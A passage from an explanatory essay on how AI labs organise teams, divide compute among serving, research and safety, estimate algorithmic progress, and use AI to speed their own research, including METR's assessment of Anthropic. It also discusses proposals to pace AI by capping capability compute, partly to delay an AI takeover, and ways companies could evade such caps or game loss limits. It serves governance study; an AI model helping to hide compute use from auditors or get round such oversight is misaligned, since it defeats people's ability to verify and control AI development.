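A single language model is different because its parameters all train together, so it can't be divided into one part for the data team and another for the architecture team. Even the experts in a mixture of experts normally train together with the router that chooses among them. When teams don't talk, the model is likely to be worse rather than more modular. For example, a pretraining team may choose settings that make later training harder. A reader of Interconnects suggested that labs' results depend so much on their structure because each lab has to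 put everything into one model. Organisation might matter less if labs could train the pieces separately and combine them later.

No lab can coordinate its researchers and engineers by having everyone talk to everyone. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 people form 190 pairs and 200 form 19,900. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to The Information, or about 10 million pairs. This is one reason to keep the core model team small as the company grows, as Interconnects recommends. The people who choose the architecture and the data have to understand each other's decisions, whereas those who collect data or write tests can work more independently.

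### Owning the stack

The stack is everything a model depends on, from the chips up to the training software. A lab that owns a layer of the stack can change it to suit the model, but also has to employ the people who build and maintain it.

Google owns more of the stack than most labs. Amin Vahdat leads a single organisation that covers custom chips, data centres, networks and the supply chain, according to the Google document *Amin Vahdat*. Albergotti reports that DeepMind works with Google's TPU team to optimise the chips for Gemini. DeepSeek, by contrast, could only suggest that chip makers support its logarithmic number format.

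Google develops both chips and models, but in separate organisations. Vahdat and Kavukcuoglu each report to Pichai, so no one below the chief executive has authority over both. Pichai can't settle every disagreement about memory size or number formats, so the two organisations have to work out most of them between themselves.

Microsoft AI has made self-sufficiency one of its principles. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, updated in August 2026, the company says it has built its training infrastructure in-house and designs its models together with Microsoft's own AI chips, so that it can optimise the whole system for its own needs. But it still trained MAI-Base-1 on Nvidia chips and fitted the model's dimensions to DeepSeek's DeepEP library. Replacing that library would have given its researchers more freedom but taken engineers away from other work.

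Many Chinese companies also prefer to build their own technology rather than buy it. The delivery company Meituan and the consumer electronics maker Xiaomi both train general-purpose language models. Interconnects attributes this to a desire to control the technology their future products will depend on. Chinese labs often make their own reinforcement learning tasks too, because they consider those sold in China poor. They still rely on other companies for chips. Researchers told Interconnects that they would buy more Nvidia chips for training if they could, and spoke well of chips from Huawei and others for inference.

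Using several chip suppliers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them but gives its engineers more work. Anthropic's job list includes a TPU kernel engineer, who writes low-level code for a chip that Google designs. A lab with three kinds of chips may need three versions of the code for a new layer, and a late version can delay the model on that kind of chip. Researchers can reduce this work by choosing designs that run well on all of the lab's chips, as DeepSeek did with its industry-standard 4-bit format.

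## How labs divide computing power

All of a lab's teams draw on the same stock of chips, however the lab organises them. Some chips serve paying customers, and the rest are used for research and development (R&D). Researchers try ideas in small experiments, put the promising ones through large test runs and then commit a cluster to final training, which is followed by reinforcement learning. R&D chips also run AI agents that write code and analyse results for the lab's own staff. Safety researchers need chips to look for dangerous behaviour and test ways of preventing it.

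| Use | Systems gain that frees chips | Research gain that makes the use more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Better scheduling, so fewer chips sit idle | More good ideas to test |
| Large test runs and final training | Higher MFU and goodput | A more efficient architecture or better data |
| Reinforcement learning | Faster generation of rollouts | Better tasks and scoring |
| Internal agents | Faster text generation | A model that can do longer tasks alone |
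| Safety research | Faster text generation for tests | A more capable model, with more risks to check |
| Serving customers | Faster text generation | A model that more people will pay for |

Faster text generation helps most of the uses in the table because customers, agents and rollouts all rely on similar serving software. Faster training code helps small experiments least, since they often run new code that nobody has tuned.

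A better model can worsen a lab's chip shortage. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. This growth can't last long, because doubling every month for a year would multiply usage by 4,096. The agents also create demand for chips beyond those they run on. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers now run more experiments, and Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more computing power.

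### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose the last measure partly because compute is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

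EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven R&D used about 12%. Neither figure includes the chips that serve customers, and the two may overlap because agents can do safety research. The 12% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers only the chips that run the agents or also the experiments the agents launch. A single week is also a short sample, since one large training run starting or ending could change every share.

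Anthropic's accounts cover a longer period. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned share sale. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. Most of that went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers.

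TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter. That was more than in the whole first half, and it equaled 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. The total included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which was much more expensive than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Research depends on customers for this money, because paying for compute "requires revenue from end customers", a phrase quoted in Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

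*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, compares the company's annualized compute spending of almost $40 billion in the third quarter with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Some earlier figures are less reliable. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* bases its 2025 figures for Anthropic on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections, and it can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

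An older Epoch AI estimate, summarised by Longterm Wiki, puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, with $5 billion for R&D and $2 billion for inference. By this estimate, most of the R&D compute probably went to experiments and unreleased models, not to the final training runs of released models. Speeding up only those final runs would therefore have left most of the R&D bill unchanged. Inference's 29% share was close to the one Anthropic reported two years later, although OpenAI's split may have changed a lot since 2024.

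Labs have so far avoided some hard choices by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Once a few labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can't keep growing faster than the supply, and new uses will more often have to displace old ones.

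### Following the chips that a serving improvement frees

Suppose the invented lab has grown to 30,000 chips. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| Use | Chips |
|---|---|
| Final training | 10,000 |
| Serving customers | 9,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,000, of which 4,000 generate rollouts |
| Experiments and test runs | 3,000 |
| Internal agents | 2,000 |
| Safety research | 1,000 |

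Engineers improve the serving software, and the same customer traffic now needs 7,200 chips instead of 9,000, which frees 1,800.

If the lab gives all 1,800 chips to experiments, the number running experiments rises from 3,000 to 4,800, an increase of 60%. The increase is this large because the lab had three times as many chips serving customers as running experiments.

The lab might instead cut its prices by a fifth. If customers then buy 25% more text, revenue stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Serving needs 7,200 × 1.25 = 9,000 chips, as many as before the improvement. If customers buy 50% more, revenue rises by 20%, but serving needs 10,800 chips. The extra 1,800 have to come from research or from a supplier, so a serving improvement can leave researchers with fewer chips than before.

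Longer contexts could also use up the saving. If memory limits how many conversations a chip can hold, and the improvement shrinks the KV cache by a fifth, each conversation can be a quarter longer on the same chips. Raising the context limit from 200,000 tokens to 250,000 would then leave no chips free for other uses.

Researchers benefit from more efficient serving even if every chip it frees from customer use goes back to serving customers. The same software generates rollouts and runs the internal agents, so the improvement also frees a fifth of those 6,000 chips, or 1,200. If the lab moved these and the 1,800 chips freed from customer use to experiments, it would double the compute for experiments. Or the lab could leave the 4,000 rollout chips where they are and get 25% more rollouts from them.

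Researchers also influence the saving, because the architecture they choose largely determines the size of the cache. A smaller cache may slightly raise the model's loss. Researchers who accept the higher loss get little in return if the product side keeps every chip the smaller cache frees, so it helps to agree beforehand who will get those chips.

Customer traffic rises and falls during the day, so some of the chips that serve it may be free for research only at night. Those chips suit short experiments better than a training run that needs thousands of chips for weeks.

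If serving customers took 30% of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, cutting that share by a fifth would save about $600 million a quarter.

### Who decides, and a public dispute

Labs publish very little about how they make these choices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's process in a 2025 interview with Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI. He said senior leaders split the chips between research and products, the heads of research divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as projects wind down. OpenAI says people, not AI agents, still choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

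Safety measures can also change how labs allocate computing power. OpenAI's report charts how the company's use of chips shifted while such measures were in force, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026).

The best-known public dispute was over safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team was to use this compute over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount.

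The promise was also based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the amount set aside didn't have to grow as OpenAI added more. If a lab's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's compute is less than 7% of the total in a year and just over 2% in two years. Even a lab that kept such a promise in full would soon be spending a small share of its compute on safety.

### A proposal to slow progress by moving chips

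*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by changing how labs allocate computing power. A lab would first log every job, who ran it and the type of chip used, and convert usage on different chips into a common unit. It would then classify each job by whether it contributes to capability research, which makes models more capable. The lab might publish the totals every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

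Once outsiders can trust the figures, the lab would move compute from capability research to serving customers and to other research, such as safety. The percentages below are Dean and Larsen's illustration and do not describe any particular lab.

| Use (illustrative shares) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the lab trains on the output | 2% | about 1% |
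| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up capability compute, which falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve their successors extremely fast) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so governments should use it to set up more durable rules. They say they are not very confident in any one detail.

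A delay of about a year is plausible given how fast labs are growing. Cutting capability research from 66% to 15% of a lab's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the lab's total compute then grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, capability research would return to its original amount in about 13 months. Serving more customers might shorten the delay, because the revenue could pay for more chips.

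Other proposals would also restrict how companies use their compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could require companies to use all their compute for inference during a temporary pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for R&D. It argues that taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training would all have significant downsides.

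Nearly all such limits are hard to verify. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but say that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%.

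### Whether systems work counts as capability research

A company under a cap would also want to classify as little work as possible as capability research. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather wrongly include harmless work than wrongly leave out work that speeds AI up. But they don't want to include everything, because then companies could not use their remaining compute for safety. Their definition leaves out narrow product development, though they would drop this exception if it proved too hard to judge.

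That could be hard for serving software. An engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run seems to be doing product development, but if the lab later uses the same code to generate rollouts, the work has also sped up capability research. Counting the work toward the cap from the start would discourage work that mainly benefits customers, while leaving it out would give the lab an easy way around the cap.

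Systems engineering uses so little compute that its classification may not matter much. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which works for small experiments that lead nowhere. But an engineer might test new chip code on a few chips for an afternoon and then use it to speed up every training run in the lab.

A cap measured in chip-hours would not count this gain. If the invented lab could use only 15% of its 30,000 chips for capability research, it would have 4,500. Raising MFU from 30% to 36% would let those chips do the work of 5,400 at the old rate, and the lab would still report 15%. Dean and Larsen's common unit adjusts for the kind of chip, but an auditor would also have to measure how efficiently the lab used its chips.

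The cap would also change what researchers gain from the serving improvement. If the lab was already at its limit, the 1,800 chips freed by the improvement could not go to capability experiments, so they would have to serve more customers or do other research. But the chips generating rollouts within the limit would still produce 25% more. Since capability researchers could not get more chips, they would have more reason to want the engineers' time.

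## What sets the pace of capability progress

A cap on chip-hours slows a lab only to the extent that its progress depends on chips. The effective-compute identity gives three sources of progress: more computing power, better use of it (MFU and goodput), and better algorithms. If the invented lab triples its computing power in a year, gets 20% more out of each chip and improves its algorithmic efficiency sixfold, its effective compute grows 3 × 1.2 × 6 = 21.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add rather than multiply, the extra chips account for 36% of that growth, better use of them for 6% and better algorithms for 58%.

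For real models, outsiders have to estimate these shares from benchmark scores and rough figures for training compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher compares how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same ability. But the best models soon score close to the maximum on most benchmarks, so old and new models often have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

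**expected score = S(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))**

*S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty. Suppose every slope is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is one point higher. It scores only 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one point above the newer model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is then two points more capable than the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

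With all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that improvements in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 6×10^25 FLOPs one year would take 10^25 the next.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that nearly agree, from Epoch AI, Amodei and a group led by Gundlach. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets a far higher figure by considering only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

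| Estimate | Basis | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute needed to reach a set performance | about 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a set performance, after removing falling hardware prices | about 3x |
| Amodei | Guess from inside a lab | about 4x |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a set capability across many benchmarks | about 6x |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025, including post-training | 16–60x |

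Matching a known ability is probably easier than reaching it first, because a later lab can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves. The other estimates are uncertain too, and Epoch AI warns that some of these could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of the statistical assumptions were relaxed.

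The effects of better algorithms are also hard to separate from those of more computing power. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* tested individual innovations and found that most brought small gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together, these improved efficiency less than tenfold, under a tenth of the total improvement extrapolated to large training runs. Most of the total came from innovations that help more as compute grows. Much of this algorithmic progress would not have appeared if labs had stopped buying chips.

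Davidson guesses how labs calculate their efficiency gains and shows how growing compute can inflate the figures. In his made-up example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the lab reports an efficiency gain of about 3. If the lab had used the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOPs, the old ones would have needed 2.5×10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5, so the rest of the reported gain depends on having more compute.

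Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's internal data, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff have since clarified that this compute figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

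Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if labs use much of their computing power to look for better algorithms. The identity counts only the chips used in the training run, so gains from the experiments that led to a better architecture are counted as algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms can therefore account for most of the estimated progress even at a lab that is very short of chips.

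### Where systems work hides

None of these estimates counts systems engineering separately. Outsiders often calculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives the same result whether the chips ran at 20% or 40% MFU. If engineers double MFU and the lab trains on twice as many tokens, the estimate shows twice the compute and no gain in efficiency.

An outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips has to assume a model FLOPs utilization (MFU). If the assumption is 30% and the true figure is 40%, the estimate is a quarter too low and the model seems 1.33 times as compute-efficient as it was, so the outsider mistakes the engineers' work for better algorithms.

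Estimates based on price have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of cheaper hardware, but better serving software also lowers the price by getting more tokens out of each chip. They count this saving as algorithmic progress unless they separate it out.

Some innovations belong to both model research and systems engineering. In multi-query attention, all the query heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Its value became clear only when models grew. Histories of AI list it as an algorithm, though its main purpose is to save memory.

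The contribution of reinforcement learning infrastructure to capability progress is probably the easiest to overlook. Reflection's sandboxes, for example, let Beam learn to write software and use tools. If a model gains a lot of ability for little extra training compute, a benchmark-based estimate counts the gain as an improvement in algorithms, even when the lab had known the method for years and lacked only the machines to run it.

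*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for up to a 20-fold improvement from system optimisation, while a critic who compared its estimate with open data put the figure at about 2-fold. Growth rates are a poor measure of the engineers' value because they leave out the losses that engineers reverse. Microsoft's MFU was about 20% both before and after several generations of new designs, so it contributed nothing to growth. But it had fallen to 16% in between, and if the engineers had left it there, the lab would have lost a fifth of its training compute.

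### Lower loss, lower capability

Labs can also measure progress by pretraining loss, which reflects both compute and algorithms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. He proposed using such figures to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve and compared loss with the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives approximate figures for four OpenAI models:

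| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Its loss of 0.876 is about equivalent to choosing among 2.40 equally likely next tokens, against 2.46 for o3. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, so they probably had the same base model or very similar ones. If so, the 15.5-point difference between their scores comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason step by step. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

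A lab that ranked its projects by loss would have put GPT-4.5, a run that occupied much of OpenAI for months, well ahead of o3. On these figures, reinforcement learning was the better way to raise benchmark scores at the time.

The scores in the table don't show that pretraining was a mistake. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without o3's training in reasoning, and its base model might well have beaten o3 after the same reinforcement learning. The table also leaves out the resources each project used, so it can't show which gained more per chip or per engineer. And the score probably favours o3, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers. Benchmarks also tend to use such tasks, while OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a model for chat.

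The figures also don't show whether research or engineering should take priority. Reinforcement learning for o3 needed a serving system that could produce many rollouts, and GPT-4.5 needed software to train across several clusters.

Loss has also become more informative since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The gap in loss between o3 and GPT-4.5 equals 14 months of progress at the old rate and two months at the new one. A lab that had concluded from o3 that pretraining no longer mattered would have missed this acceleration.

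It's unclear how much of the fall comes from bigger runs, better algorithms or more code in the training data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks compute efficiency explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Loss would probably work better as a research tool than as an official limit. Each lab measures it on its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' curves but not their levels. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also points out that labs could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where loss can't be used to detect progress.

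### When AI writes the code

AI could itself increase any of the three sources of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says productivity almost certainly rose by less than that.

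Much of this is systems work. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Claude also reviews code changes before engineers merge them. Judging by a test on old code, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

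Anthropic also gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so no lab should expect a speedup close to 52 times on a real training run.

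Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, read results and talk to each other. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR converts one into the other:

**researcher speed-up = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent on code)**

If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, assuming new code is as useful as old code. In an earlier METR trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks, so part of the eightfold growth may be padding. People also write tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central guess for the speed-up is about 2.5.

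The formula treats code and other work as partly interchangeable. If every hour of thinking needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who split their time evenly between thinking and coding could at most have doubled their code output, however fast AI wrote it. Anthropic's code output grew eightfold, so either researchers found useful ways to replace other work with code, or much of the extra code was of little use.

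In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent claimed to produce 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought this very unlikely.

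### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures describe the work that goes into research. METR tried to measure how much faster the models were improving in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed study of the question by outsiders. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

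Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. The missing parts include its own estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

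METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, whose scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Some of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

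When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 estimate exaggerates the acceleration because it measures the rise from a starting point that was too low.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

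*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is one factor in the pace of capability progress. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models show a similar change a year later, perhaps because Anthropic got this kind of training working later than OpenAI did.

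This would explain why each company sped up once, and it would credit the people who built a new kind of training rather than AI that does engineering. METR may have seen evidence against it, since its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted. Outsiders can't rule it out from the scores alone.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes METR's result is correct and works out how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of the old rate and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

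Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute is growing at the same rate as before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for a 2x to 3x speed-up in algorithmic progress, which implies a 4x to 9x speed-up in researchers' work. She raises the estimate for researchers' work to about 10x today because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

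### The share of experiment compute

Tadepalli questions the assumption that experiment compute kept growing at the old rate, given a lab's incentive to find more chips for faster researchers. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

**software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45**

Doubling only the research work done by people and AI multiplies progress by 1.46. Doubling only the compute the lab uses for R&D multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both multiplies it by 2.

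If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the lab also multiplies its R&D compute by *K*, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in this ratio attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other causes.

The assumption also changes how much more productive the researchers must have become. With no extra compute, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.2 for software progress to go 1.9 times as fast. If the lab increased compute by the same factor as labour, a factor of 1.9 would be enough. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 falls between these figures, though it dates from July and covers only the effect of coding agents.

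Tadepalli has no direct figures for Anthropic's R&D compute and infers the increase from what the company would have wanted to do. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown very fast, but only growth above the old rate could explain an acceleration, because the baseline already includes growth at that rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but left open whether experiment compute had grown faster. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

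He also assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, which is probably false, since Anthropic has paid much more for short-term capacity than for chips under long contracts. If compute gets more expensive as a lab buys more, the lab buys less of it, and AI's share of the credit rises. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that the cost of the next chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the lab's R&D compute to bring AI's share back up to 80%. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in the formula, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

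Anthropic might have reallocated its chips too slowly to keep up with its researchers. But Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He finds that hard to believe, because the company constantly reconsiders where its chips go.

METR's staff interviews support part of Tadepalli's case. One researcher at Anthropic said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. METR itself, however, expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can get more chips for its experiments when it needs them, and that limiting its R&D compute would therefore be an effective way to slow it down.

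The 80% and 44% figures may partly measure different things. If AI made researchers faster and the lab bought chips because of it, neither would have happened without AI, so AI deserves credit for both. But if the lab had added the AI and no chips, progress would have sped up much less. The lower figure is more useful to someone choosing between chips and AI agents, or to a government considering limiting one of them.

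### What becomes scarce next

One forecast is that cheap engineering makes computing power and judgement the scarce resources. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster team still needs cluster time, electricity and clean data to check its ideas. Anthropic describes the same effect through Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a computer gains from speeding up one of its parts:

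**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)**

If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and one idea in ten works, so it finds 10 improvements. AI agents then raise the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000. The lab can still test only 100 of them, and if it picks at random, it still finds 10 improvements. If it could pick ideas that work one time in five, it would find 20, as many as it would by doubling its chips.

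The rival forecast is that AI will ease these shortages too. Systems engineering is the most obvious way to ease the shortage of chips. Experiments often run on untuned code because tuning a layer that may be gone next week isn't worth an engineer's time. The tuning can still be worthwhile if an agent does it. If agents made every experiment run twice as fast, the lab could test 200 ideas a month on the same chips, and progress would be 1.37 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

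Like any gain in MFU, this one is limited. Going from an MFU of 30% to 100%, which nobody expects, would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 and could happen only once. Adding chips doesn't have this limit. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, and by the same formula, that alone multiplies the pace of research by 1.6 each year. Agents also use chips, so some of the compute they save goes to running them.

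Judgement is harder to predict. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude to suggest a next step instead. A model given the outcome of the session rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher did badly. In another 127 cases where the researcher's next step was already good, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

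In one research project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two people had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment and used about $18,000 of compute, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

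Anthropic argues that this kind of work matters most because AI usually advances through many small improvements and rarely through a great idea. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

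Computing power and judgement seem most likely to limit the labs first. AI will most likely ease the shortage of computing power before the shortage of judgement, because speeding up code has a clear measure of success. Labs can't tell whether they chose the right experiment until it is over, and sometimes not until a full-size run.

If AI takes over judgement too, progress could feed on itself even with a fixed number of chips. Whether it does depends on a ratio that Davidson calls *r*:

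***r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of the inputs to AI research**

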